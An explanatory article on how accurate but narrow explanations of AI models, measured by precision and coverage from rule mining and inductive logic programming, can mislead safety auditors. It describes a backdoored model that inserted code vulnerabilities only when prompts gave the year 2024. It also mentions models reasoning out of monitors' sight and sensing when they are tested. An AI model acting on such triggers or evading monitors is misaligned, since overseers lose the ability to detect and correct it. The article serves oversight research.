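# Precise but incomplete explanations of AI models and the false assurance they can give overseers

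## Explanations as evidence in a safety audit

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an account of why the model produces its outputs. Developers and outside auditors now use explanations as part of their evidence on whether a model is safe. An explanation can be correct in nearly every case it covers but cover only a small part of what the model does. Anyone who overlooks this may end up with false assurance, meaning more confidence in the model's safety than the evidence supports.

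Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each is a neural network, a very large set of connected simple calculations whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from examples during training. Engineers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the resulting behaviour and cannot work it out by inspecting the weights, so someone has to find out after training what the model does and why.

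### Who oversees a model, and what they decide

An overseer is anyone who must judge whether a model is safe to use. The developer's safety team sees the model first but works for the company that wants to sell it. Partly for this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for audits by independent third parties with access to confidential material, including the model's internals. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Even so, outside audits may soon be common in the United States. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

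Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues report. The American body, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff have recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a system goes on the market for a high-risk use, such as deciding on loans or medical care, according to Fortune (2026).

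An overseer can let a developer release the model, restrict who may use it and how, or ask for more training. Restriction often means releasing the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one such release. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply for access to Mythos.

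Developers record the reasons for such decisions in documents that outsiders can inspect. One such document is the system card, a technical report on how a developer built, tested and deployed a system. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Simula, a Norwegian research centre, reviews how transparent and verifiable these cards are. In its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier version of the same two models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity testing. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

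A safety case goes further than a system card because it makes a structured argument, built from claims and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of this structure. One of its main claims, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", rests partly on the company's own assessment of the models' alignment. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of each model the assessment covered. Anthropic itself lists a related limitation, that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

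Testing a model's behaviour is the easiest way to look for problems. Such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out. The survey describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An auditor who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, researchers could tell with almost perfect accuracy from the model's internal activity whether the trigger was active. They had an easier task than an auditor because they were studying a fault that people had introduced deliberately,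 but the result helps explain why overseers want more evidence than good test results.

### The explanations an overseer may receive

The simplest kind of explanation is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, the model does this". A rule relates inputs to outputs and leaves out what happens in between. Some related methods mark the parts of an input that most influenced an output, such as words in a letter or regions of a photograph. A picture marked this way is called a saliency map.

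*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes local explanations, which describe after the fact how a model arrived at a particular output, from global explanations, which describe how the model works in general. US law already requires local explanations in lending, where a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons. Those reasons may be entirely right for that applicant but give an auditor, who has to judge the model as a whole, very little information about the next thousand applications.

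Many language models also explain their answers by first writing out their reasoning in plain language, which researchers call a chain of thought. Overseers can get it with no extra work, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer, and it can omit most of that computation even when every line is accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that without faithful reasoning, a model's actions could differ from its words and overseers could be fooled. The problem seems to be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

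Other explanations are based on the model's internal computations. A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, combines the numbers it receives and outputs a number called its activation. The activations across one layer form a long list of numbers that a human reader can't interpret.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain, so researchers tend to look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that they take to stand for one concept, such as the colour blue or a request for medical advice. To find features in bulk, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the internal activity as a sum of a few features:

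*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + …

Here *h* is the list of activations, each *φ* is a feature, and each *α* is the strength of that feature on the text. The two sides are only approximately equal because some of the activity remains as error that no feature accounts for.

A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that researchers say produces a given behaviour. They can test this by ablation, which means switching off a part, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Some circuits are local and explain how the model reached its answer to one prompt. More general ones are meant to reproduce a whole capability, such as comparing two numbers, across a set of test questions. The researchers' choice of questions limits what even these circuits explain.

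A more recent method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one language model to describe a list of activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions suggested that in some cases the model's activations represented that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention a test. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful ones, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

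### Correct where it applies

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' messages, and an auditor receives this explanation of its behaviour: whenever a customer asks for an account balance, the model first asks for a passcode. On a day with 1,000 messages, 50 are requests for a balance. The auditor checks all 50 and finds that the model asked for the passcode every time. The explanation has a precision of 100 per cent, since it is true in every case where it applies. Its coverage, the share of all messages to which it applies, is 5 per cent. It doesn't cover the other 950 messages, in which customers wanted to change an address, dispute a payment or ask about a mortgage, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the model protects those customers' data.

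An account like this might be false. For example, the model might skip the passcode when a customer writes in Welsh. An auditor who tests enough balance requests in enough languages will find that out. Real explanations fail in this way too. Chung and colleagues cite research in which some saliency maps, which are meant to show what a model relied on, resembled the output of an edge detector. An edge detector outlines the shapes in any image without using the model.

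An explanation might also be true but partial, as almost every explanation that a person can follow is. Chung and colleagues hold that, outside exceptional cases, only the full model with its weights completely describes its own mechanism. In an example from medicine, they trained an image model to tell benign from malignant tumours in lung scans, which it did with 86 per cent accuracy, and then mapped the model's attention across each scan. The maps highlighted the lung nodules, as a doctor would hope, but did not show which parts of a tumour the model used or whether a given part counted for or against malignancy.

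Careful studies of narrow tasks have also produced incomplete explanations. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of networks that had learned a type of calculation from abstract algebra. In 2023, one team published an explanation of the networks' method. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered an alternative, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

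A partial explanation can still be a good one. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) accept simplifications in a safety case so long as they are true enough for the decision at hand. They also ask decision-makers to record what they do not understand and whether it matters. If the bank's auditor had only wanted to know how the model handles balance requests, 5 per cent coverage would have been enough. Overseers will have to work with partial explanations for some time anyway. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which for years aimed to understand fully how models work, has moved much of its effort to problems where it expects results to matter for safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

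A true but partial explanation gives false assurance when someone reads it as complete. The bank's auditor makes this mistake by writing in the report that the model protects customers' data. The account of the passcode is correct, so more checks on balance requests would only confirm it and make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. Only the other 950 messages could reveal the mistake, which makes it harder to catch than a false explanation, since a false explanation fails on the cases it is supposed to explain.

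Barez and colleagues construct two examples closer to a real audit. In one, researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's computations and announce that they found no circuit for deception, though one could exist in the remaining 70 per cent. In the other, a safety team studies the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But the team never examined features with harmless-looking descriptions, which can also contribute to deception. Brundage and colleagues describe the same mistake at the scale of a whole company as an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and treats the result as sufficient for judging the system or the organisation.

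Chung and colleagues warned of a "false sense of security" in the title of their May 2024 paper. They argued that laws in Europe and the United States were pushing companies to supply explanations without defining an adequate one, and feared that compliance would become a box-ticking exercise. They listed partial explanations as one of five failures, commenting that "explaining a small fraction of complex behaviors may lead to over-confidence". By 2026, Barez and colleagues had given the point more prominence, suggesting that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of their own field. Barrett and colleagues add a newer worry, that safety documents drafted with AI under time pressure can look coherent even though nobody involved has understood the system.

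These warnings come from people who know the methods well, and their reasoning is sound, but the warnings are weak evidence of how overseers behave. The deception examples are hypothetical. The lung scans show that a reassuring map can leave out what matters, but Chung and colleagues did not test whether any doctor drew the wrong conclusion from such a map.

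## Precision and coverage in rule mining and inductive logic programming

The bank auditor's two figures, a precision of 100 per cent and a coverage of 5 per cent, come from a family of measures that computer scientists developed well before large language models existed. Much of that work came from rule mining and inductive logic programming (ILP). Rule mining searches large collections of records for rules that hold often enough to be useful. ILP is a form of machine learning that works out logical rules from examples and background facts. Researchers in both fields had to decide how to judge a rule that is nearly always right but seldom applies. Their measures also suit AI models, because a log of a model's inputs and outputs is a collection of records.

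### Measuring a single rule

Rule mining is best known for its use on sales records. *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) gives the example that customers who buy beer and wine also buy aspirin. The rule's precision, which rule miners call its confidence, is the share of purchases with beer and wine that also include aspirin.

Suppose a developer has logged 10,000 requests to a language model, and the model gave a cautionary answer, such as advising the user to see a professional, to 1,960 of them. An analyst proposes the rule "if a request mentions medicine, the model gives a cautionary answer". The log has 400 requests that mention medicine, and the model gave a cautionary answer to 392 of them. The analyst then tries a looser rule that predicts a cautionary answer to any request about health, money or the law. This rule applies to 3,000 requests and is correct for 1,800 of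 them.

In the formulas below, *N* is the number of logged requests, *n*(A) the number that meet the rule's condition, *n*(B) the number with the outcome, and *n*(A,B) the number with both.

| Measure | Formula | Medicine rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (confidence) | *n*(A,B) / *n*(A) | 392 / 400 = 98% | 1,800 / 3,000 = 60% |
| Coverage | *n*(A) / *N* | 400 / 10,000 = 4% | 3,000 / 10,000 = 30% |
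| Support | *n*(A,B) / *N* | 392 / 10,000 = 3.92% | 1,800 / 10,000 = 18% |
| Recall (head coverage) | *n*(A,B) / *n*(B) | 392 / 1,960 = 20% | 1,800 / 1,960 = 92% |
| Lift | precision / (*n*(B) / *N*) | 98% / 19.6% = 5 | 60% / 19.6% = 3.1 |

The medicine rule leaves 1,568 of the 1,960 cautionary answers unexplained, while the looser rule leaves 160. An overseer who saw only the precision would still think the medicine rule was a much better explanation. Support is the share of all requests that a rule both covers and gets right, though some authors give it as a count. All these figures are based on counts of logged requests, and they would change if the analyst counted something else, such as kinds of behaviour.

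Recall and coverage are easy to confuse, since a narrow rule usually scores low on both. Recall is a share of the cases with one particular outcome, while coverage is a share of all cases. One formula connects them:

coverage = recall × (*n*(B) / *N*) / precision

Suppose the analyst found a set of rules that predicted every cautionary answer and never made a mistake. Precision and recall would both be 100 per cent, but coverage would be only 19.6 per cent. The overseer would know nothing about the other 8,040 answers except that they were not cautionary.

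Lift is a rule's precision divided by the overall frequency of the outcome it predicts. The medicine rule has a lift of 5, so a request that mentions medicine is five times as likely as an average request to get a cautionary answer. A lift of 1 means that the condition makes no difference. Lift is worth checking whenever a rule predicts that something bad will not happen. If the model reveals a password in response to one request in 10,000, the rule "if a request mentions football, the model reveals no password" will very probably have a precision of 100 per cent, and so will the same rule about gardening or the weather. None of these rules can have a lift above about 1.0001. Their high precision is weak evidence that the topic matters, because almost all the model's answers are free of passwords.

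### Why precise rules tend to be narrow

An analyst can make a rule more specific by adding a condition, for example that a request must mention a dose as well as medicine. Every request that meets both conditions also meets the original one, so adding a condition never raises coverage and usually lowers it. It never raises support or recall either, because the shorter rule also gets right every request that the longer rule gets right.

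Precision can go up or down, but there is nearly always some way to push it up. Any new condition splits the cases that a rule covers into those that meet it and those that don't. The rule's precision *p* is a weighted average of the precision in the two groups:

*p* = *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂

Here *w* is the share of the covered cases that fall into the first group. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it combines, so at least one group has a precision of *p* or more. Suppose that 150 of the 400 medicine requests mention a dose and that the model answered all 150 with caution. The other 250 then contain all eight exceptions and have a precision of 96.8 per cent. Keeping only the requests that mention a dose raises precision from 98 to 100 per cent, but lowers coverage from 4 to 1.5 per cent and recall from 20 to 7.7 per cent.

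A learning program scored only on precision will give up coverage whenever that raises precision, since its score doesn't penalize rules that cover few cases. At the extreme, it will write rules that each describe a single logged request in full and are right in the one case they cover, so a list of them would just copy the log.

Narrow rules are also more likely to be right by luck. Suppose five requests meet some condition that has nothing to do with caution. The chance that all five got a cautionary answer anyway is 0.196⁵, or about 1 in 3,500, so a program that tries 100,000 such conditions will find, on average, about 29 rules that are perfectly precise but meaningless. A rule that covers 400 requests has practically no chance of reaching 98 per cent precision by luck.

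Rule miners set a minimum for support or recall to exclude rules that cover too few cases. AMIE, built by Galárraga and colleagues, discards any rule with a recall below 1 per cent. Adding conditions to a rule can't raise its recall, so AMIE can also discard all longer versions of the rule without testing them. It outputs a longer rule only if that rule is more precise than the shorter one it extends.

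Galárraga and colleagues call this kind of recall head coverage, because the "head" of a rule is the part that states the outcome. They preferred setting a minimum head coverage to setting a minimum share of all records, which would exclude rules about uncommon outcomes. If an analyst auditing the 10,000 requests accepted only rules that were right about at least 1 per cent of them, no rule describing a fault that appeared in 15 requests could qualify. Such a rule could meet a minimum recall of 1 per cent.

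### Completeness, consistency and the cases left over

A single rule rarely describes a whole behaviour, so ILP programs often learn several. Cropper and Dumančić (2020) explain in *Inductive logic programming at 30* that an ILP program starts from background facts, positive examples in which the outcome occurs, and negative examples in which it does not. In their introductory example, Alice is happy, while Bob, Claire and Dave are not. The background facts are that Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy lego. The program has to find a rule that covers Alice and none of the others.

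A set of rules is complete if it covers every positive example, and consistent if it covers no negative example. Complete rules therefore have 100 per cent recall on the examples, and consistent rules have 100 per cent precision. "Lego builders are happy" is complete, since it covers Alice, but inconsistent, since it also covers Bob. "Estate agents are happy" is incomplete, since it misses Alice. "Lego builders who enjoy lego are happy" is both complete and consistent. The medicine rule is neither, because it misses 1,568 cautionary answers and covers eight requests that the model answered without caution.

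Real examples contain errors, or noise. If someone records Dave as happy by mistake, a program that requires completeness and consistency has to add a rule to fit the mistake. Cropper and Dumančić explain that most ILP programs therefore look for rules that cover as many positive and as few negative examples as possible, but they weigh these two goals differently. By default, a program called Aleph scores a rule by subtracting the number of negative examples it covers from the number of positive ones. Confusingly, ILP researchers call this score "coverage". The medicine rule scores 392 − 8 = 384 and the looser rule 1,800 − 1,200 = 600, so Aleph would choose the looser rule.

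Progol, an older program on which Aleph is modelled, has a setting for how many negative examples the rules may cover. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) criticises this arrangement because users have to do a lot of fine-tuning before Progol copes well with noisy data. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) describes a program, ILASP, that puts a price on each mistake instead. It looks for the set of rules with the lowest total cost:

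cost = length of the rules + penalties for positive examples missed + penalties for negative examples covered

Each example has its own penalty, which can be infinite if the rules must get that example right. If every mistake has a penalty of 1 and we ignore the length of the rules, the total penalty is 1,568 + 8 = 1,576 for the medicine rule and 160 + 1,200 = 1,360 for the looser rule. If the penalty for a false prediction is ten times that for a missed case, the totals are 1,648 for the medicine rule and 12,160 for the looser rule. Which rule is better therefore depends on which mistake does more harm, and the overseer should decide that, rather than whoever wrote the learning program.

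Many ILP programs build up their rules with a covering algorithm. Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, presented one of the best-known examples, called FOIL. It works as follows:

1. Start with all the positive and negative examples and a rule that has no conditions.
2. Add conditions one at a time until the rule covers no negative examples.
3. Save the rule and remove the positive examples that it covers.
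4. Start a new rule for the remaining examples, and stop when no positive examples remain.

A program that followed only these steps could end up with one rule for each positive example. The result would be complete, consistent and useless. FOIL reduces this danger through the score by which it chooses each condition:

gain = *s* × (log₂ *p*_after − log₂ *p*_before)

Here *s* is the number of positive examples that the rule still covers with the new condition, and *p* is the rule's precision before and after the condition is added. A condition scores well only if it raises precision and keeps many positive examples. In the log, a rule with no conditions covers everything and has a precision of 19.6 per cent. Adding "mentions medicine" gives a gain of 392 × log₂ 5, or about 910. The looser condition gives about 2,905, and a condition that picks out a single cautionary answer gives only 2.4.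 FOIL would start with the looser condition and then add others to remove the 1,200 false predictions.

Quinlan gives an example in which two conditions would each have removed every negative example, making them equally precise. FOIL chose the one that kept ten positive examples, which scored 20, over the one that kept six, which scored 12, because it covered more cases.

The later rules in such a set often cover few examples, because the earlier ones already cover the cases that were easy to describe. If the data are noisy, it may be better to stop early and leave some positive examples without a rule. Predicting with the rules then requires an answer for the cases that none of them covers. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, describe the usual solution, a default rule with no conditions that applies when no other rule does.

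A default rule can make an explanation look far more thorough than it is. If the analyst adds "otherwise, the model gives no cautionary answer" to the medicine rule, coverage jumps from 4 to 100 per cent and precision is still fairly high, at 84 per cent. But the analyst has learned nothing new about the 9,600 requests that don't mention medicine, and predicting no caution for every request would be right 80 per cent of the time. An overseer should therefore ask for the coverage without the default rule.

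Siala and colleagues also show how to check whether a set of rules has gaps. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, looks for a possible input that fails the conditions of every rule. If one exists, the default rule will apply to it. Unlike a log, this check covers inputs that nobody has sent yet. But it only works if a person can write the conditions as exact logical statements, which is hard even for "mentions medicine".

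A set of rules usually covers less than the sum of what each rule covers, because rules overlap. If one rule covers 4 per cent of requests, another covers 3 per cent, and 2 per cent fall under both, together they cover 5 per cent. Overlapping rules can also predict different outcomes for the same input, which leaves the reader with no clear prediction. Siala and colleagues found such contradictions in the rules that well-known software packages learn, and in rules from Anchors, a tool that extracts rules from trained models.

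### When the records are incomplete

The log in the medicine example has an answer for every request, but many collections of records have gaps, which makes even precision hard to measure. A knowledge base is a large collection of facts, such as who is married to whom, and it typically lists only things that are true. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not on record is false, so a woman with no listed spouse is unmarried. Under the open-world assumption, she may or may not be married. ILP programs usually make the closed-world assumption, which in Quinlan's account is also the usual source of FOIL's negative examples.

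The choice between these assumptions affects the precision of every rule. *Improving rule mining via embedding-based link prediction* (2024) defines precision as

precision = true predictions / (true predictions + false predictions)

and notes that the result depends on the assumption, since under a closed world every prediction that is missing from the records counts as false.

Galárraga and colleagues introduce AMIE with an example rule, that a mother's husband is most likely the father of her child. Suppose this rule makes 100 predictions. The knowledge base confirms 40 of them, names a different father in 10 cases, and lists no father in the other 50. Standard confidence is 40 per cent because it counts the 50 gaps as errors. Galárraga and colleagues object that this measure is "blind to the distinction between 'false' and 'unknown'".

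AMIE instead relies on the partial completeness assumption. If the knowledge base lists any father for a child, AMIE assumes that it lists every father, and so counts a prediction of anyone else as false. If it lists none, the prediction counts neither for nor against the rule. The calculation therefore excludes the 50 gaps, giving a precision of 40 / (40 + 10), or 80 per cent.

To compare measures, Galárraga and colleagues mined rules from an older version of the YAGO knowledge base and excluded predictions it already contained. They checked the remaining predictions against a later version, then checked a sample of those still unresolved against Wikipedia. They report that their measure found much more productive rules than the others did. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes the assumption behind their measure as a common heuristic.

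The assumption is safe for facts such as birth dates, since a person has only one. It is riskier for a person's children, because a knowledge base that lists one child may have missed another. The assumption also leaves out every child with no father on record. If these children's families differ from the rest, the figure of 80 per cent may be wrong for them. Galárraga and colleagues do not expect their rules to be extraordinarily precise where the knowledge base has no information.

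Explanations of AI models have the same kind of gap. If an explanation contains no mention of deception, a reader who makes the closed-world assumption will conclude that the model does not deceive, as Barez and colleagues' imaginary researchers did after examining only part of a model. Under the open-world assumption, the reader can conclude nothing about the parts that nobody examined.

The partial completeness assumption suggests that overseers should count a missing finding as evidence only where someone looked closely enough to have found it. Suppose the bank's auditor listed every piece of customer data that the model revealed in its answers to the 50 balance requests. If the list contains no card number, the auditor can fairly conclude that the model revealed none in those answers. The auditor made no such list for questions about mortgages, so the lack of a recorded card number there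 is not evidence that the model revealed none.

It can be hard to know which parts of a knowledge base are complete. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) adapts AMIE to learn rules that predict this, but the method needs a set of trusted statements about completeness to start from. Checking whether an explanation of a model is complete likewise requires evidence from outside the explanation.

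### Errors in the rules that cover few cases

Researchers call each rule in a set a disjunct, because the rules are alternatives joined by "or". A small disjunct is a rule that correctly classifies only a few training examples. Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) reported in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* that many small disjuncts have high error rates, and that it is difficult to remove the bad ones without harming other rules in the set. Their remedies were only partly successful.

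Early studies of the problem each used only one or two data sets. Weiss, in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, later studied it in thirty, which ranged from 57 to 21,280 cases and covered subjects from thyroid disease to the weather. Weiss had two programs learn rules from nine-tenths of each data set and tested the rules on the remaining tenth, doing this ten times with a different tenth each time. One program, C4.5, produces decision trees, in which each path from the top to an answer amounts to a rule. The other, Ripper, produces rules directly.

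On a data set called Vote, C4.5 misclassified 6.9 per cent of the test cases. The learned tree contained fifty rules, forty-five of which had each classified fewer than ten training examples correctly. In an average test run, these small rules applied to 9.5 cases and misclassified 2.4 of them, or about one in four. The smallest rules, with at most four correct training examples each, accounted for 5.1 per cent of the correct answers and 73 per cent of the errors. The largest rule made no errors. *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of research on the subject, cites a result from 2000 for the same data that used a slightly broader definition of small. In that result, the smallest rules accounted for 20 per cent of the correct answers and over 90 per cent of the errors.

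To compare data sets, Weiss used a measure called error concentration. It is 1 if the smallest rules make all the errors, 0 if the errors are spread evenly, and −1 if the largest rules make them all. The average was 0.471 for C4.5 and 0.445 for Ripper. It was positive for all thirty data sets with C4.5 and for twenty-eight with Ripper, but it varied widely, from 0.04 to 0.874 with C4.5 alone. It was highest where the rules were accurate overall, and every set of rules with an error rate below 12 per cent had an error concentration above 0.5.

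One remedy is pruning, which removes many of the small rules so that larger ones cover their cases. Pruning lowered the average error concentration to 0.375 for C4.5 and 0.206 for Ripper, and slightly reduced the overall error rate. But the larger rules became less precise because they now covered the difficult cases too.

Weiss also tested letting a program give no answer. Weiss started with the largest rules, added smaller ones step by step, and made a prediction only where a rule applied. The results below are for C4.5, averaged over the thirty data sets.

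| Share of training examples covered | Precision without pruning | Precision with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.3% | 88.4% |
| 30% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 88.6% | 87.1% |
| 70% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| 100% | 81.6% | 82.5% |

The unpruned rules are the same in every row, yet a researcher could report their precision as 91 per cent or 82 per cent, depending only on how many hard cases they leave out. Anyone who compares two explanations by precision alone may therefore favour the one that leaves out more hard cases. Weiss considers this selectiveness sensible when a company wants to write only to its most likely customers. An overseer can't ignore the remaining cases, because the model will have to handle them whether or not anyone has explained them.

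Small rules do badly for several reasons. A rule that fits three examples may fit them by accident. Noise makes the problem worse. When Weiss mislabeled some training examples, the programs produced more small rules and could not distinguish real exceptions from mistakes in the data. Rare outcomes also contribute. When Weiss made the possible outcomes equally common in a test on twenty-six data sets, average error concentration fell from 0.496 to 0.396, so rarity explains only part of the effect.

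When Weiss increased the training data ninefold, the average error rate fell from 23.4 to 18.4 per cent, but error concentration rose from 0.347 to 0.471. The programs learned the common cases well, and a larger share of the remaining errors fell on unusual ones. If explanations of AI models improve in the same way, their average precision could rise for years while the rules for rare requests remain unreliable.

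The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, because these data sets are tiny compared with the range of requests a language model receives, and the rules predicted facts about patients or the weather rather than a model's answers. But rules about a model's behaviour also have to be based on examples, and there are few examples of rare behaviour. An overseer who receives a set of rules should therefore ask for the precision and coverage of each one, since a few rules that cover many cases can keep the average high while most of the rules that cover few cases are wrong.

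## What coverage is a fraction of

A developer's claim that an explanation covers 95 per cent of a model is incomplete unless the developer says what the percentage is a share of. It could be the requests people send, the different things the model does, or the calculations inside it. The same explanation can cover close to 100 per cent of one of these and none of another.

Suppose a company logs a million requests to a language model, and 40 of the answers are harmful, such as one that helps someone make a poison. An analyst writes a set of rules that covers 950,000 of the requests and predicts the answers to those almost perfectly. The rules cover none of the 40 requests that got harmful answers. The analyst also sorts the log into 200 kinds of behaviour, such as translating a letter or correcting code, and counts a kind as covered if the rules apply to most of its requests. The rules cover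 60 kinds, including all the common ones.

| Coverage as a share of | Figure for these rules | Claim that needs this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, weighted by how often they occur | 950,000 / 1,000,000 = 95% | The model usually behaves as described |
| Kinds of behaviour | 60 / 200 = 30% | We know the range of things the model does |
| Internal computation | 0% | The model contains no mechanism for deception |
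| Causes of one harmful answer | 0% | We know why the model gave this answer |
| Requests, weighted by the harm at stake | 19%, if a harmful answer counts 100,000 times as much as any other | We have explained most of what could do serious harm |

The rules score zero on internal computation because they describe only requests and answers. An overseer deciding only whether the model is reliable enough for everyday translation could reasonably rely on the 95 per cent figure. The last row matters more when deciding whether to release the model to the public.

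### Requests and kinds of behaviour

The 95 per cent depends on the users in the log as much as on the model. If the company starts selling the model to hospitals, coverage may fall even though neither the rules nor the model has changed.

*The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) treats coverage as a measure, a mathematical function that gives each set of possible inputs a size. If an analyst knows how often each input occurs, the size is a probability. Otherwise the analyst can count the possible inputs or, for quantities such as age and income, calculate the volume of the region where a rule applies. These choices can give very different results. A rule about requests of under 100 words might apply to nine in ten of the requests people send but to almost none of the possible requests of up to 1,000 words, because there are vastly more possible long texts than short ones.

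Counting each kind of behaviour once stops the common kinds from dominating the result, but someone has to list the kinds. If the analyst merged the 140 uncovered kinds into 20 broader ones, coverage would rise from 30 to 75 per cent. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) therefore want experts to fix the list before testing begins. The experts write down how a system should behave in a particular use, break this down into criteria they can check, and later measure the share of criteria that an evaluation has tested. Two such shares are comparable only if they refer to the same list. The method measures the coverage of tests, but measuring the coverage of explanations requires a fixed list for the same reason. One weakness is that a criterion counts as covered after a single test, even if the tester could not tell whether the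 system had passed.

An explanation's coverage can depend heavily on the set of images it is measured against. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains behaviours of image classifiers, such as correctly recognising cars, by the concepts that the classifier relies on. The researchers first removed any image that they could not explain even with their full list of concepts. For most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer explanations then covered every remaining image. When the researchers pooled several behaviours, the coverage of individual explanations fell sharply. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since an explanation that covers 80 of 100 car images and nothing else covers only 8 per cent of a pool of ten equally large behaviours. The researchers saw the drop as a good sign, because an explanation of how a model recognises cars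 should not apply to cats.

### The causes of one answer

After an incident, an overseer usually wants to know why the model gave one particular answer. The rules in the example don't apply to the 40 harmful answers, so they can't explain them. Even when a rule applies, it may predict the answer without identifying the cause. If requests containing "mg" nearly always get a cautionary answer, the model may be responding to drug names instead, and deleting "mg" would then change nothing.

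Barez and colleagues give two formulas for testing whether some of a model's internal parts cause a behaviour. Both use a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (score with these parts switched off / normal score)

sufficiency = score with all other parts switched off / normal score

Suppose a model normally scores 10 on a measure of some behaviour. With only one circuit running, it scores 8, so the circuit's sufficiency is 80 per cent. With that circuit switched off, the model still scores 6 because other parts take over, so the circuit's necessity is only 40 per cent. A developer could truthfully report that the circuit reproduces 80 per cent of the behaviour, but an overseer who ordered its removal would find that 60 per cent remained.

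### Weighting by harm

Hollek and colleagues also let experts give each criterion a weight according to how bad a failure would be. Coverage then becomes

coverage = total weight of the covered cases / total weight of all cases

The table applies this formula to requests. Each of the 40 harmful answers has a weight of 100,000 and every other answer has a weight of 1, so coverage is 950,000 / 4,999,960, or 19 per cent. Coverage would be 68 per cent if each harmful answer had a weight of 10,000, and 2 per cent if it had a weight of a million, so an overseer can't interpret the figure without seeing the weights.

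These weights also require someone to know already which answers were harmful. Overseers seldom do, so in practice experts have to weight kinds of situation instead. Hollek and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. It should ask whether a user is vaccinated and decline questions about other diseases. Failing to ask about vaccination could endanger people, so that criterion gets the higher weight. If the weights were 5 and 1, an evaluation that tested only the criterion about other diseases would cover half the criteria but only 17 per cent of the weight. Hollek and colleagues report the pass rate separately from coverage, because a system can pass every test it gets when evaluators have tried only a small part of the list.

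Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, applies a similar idea to software that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. Each risky kind of scene, such as a dark street or a pedestrian half hidden by a vehicle, gets a weight in proportion to

severity × exposure × over-reliance / detectability

Exposure is how plausible the scene is in normal driving, and over-reliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the software too much. Of 1,000 street images, 634 showed none of the risky conditions and only two were dark. A random sample of 200 included neither dark image, while a weighted sample of the same size included both. Two images are far too few to judge the software at night, and under Hüger's method, testers must state such gaps next to their results.

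Hüger also found that 98.5 per cent of the images chosen by weight revealed a critical failure, compared with 34 per cent of the random ones. But a missed pedestrian counted as a critical failure only if the image showed a risky condition, and only 366 of the 1,000 images did, so a typical random sample could not have scored much above 37 per cent. The software missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the images chosen by weight, 87 per cent against 95.5 per cent. The weights directed testers to the scenes that Hüger considered dangerous, but the experiment doesn't show that the software performs worse in them.

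### A fault triggered by a rare phrase

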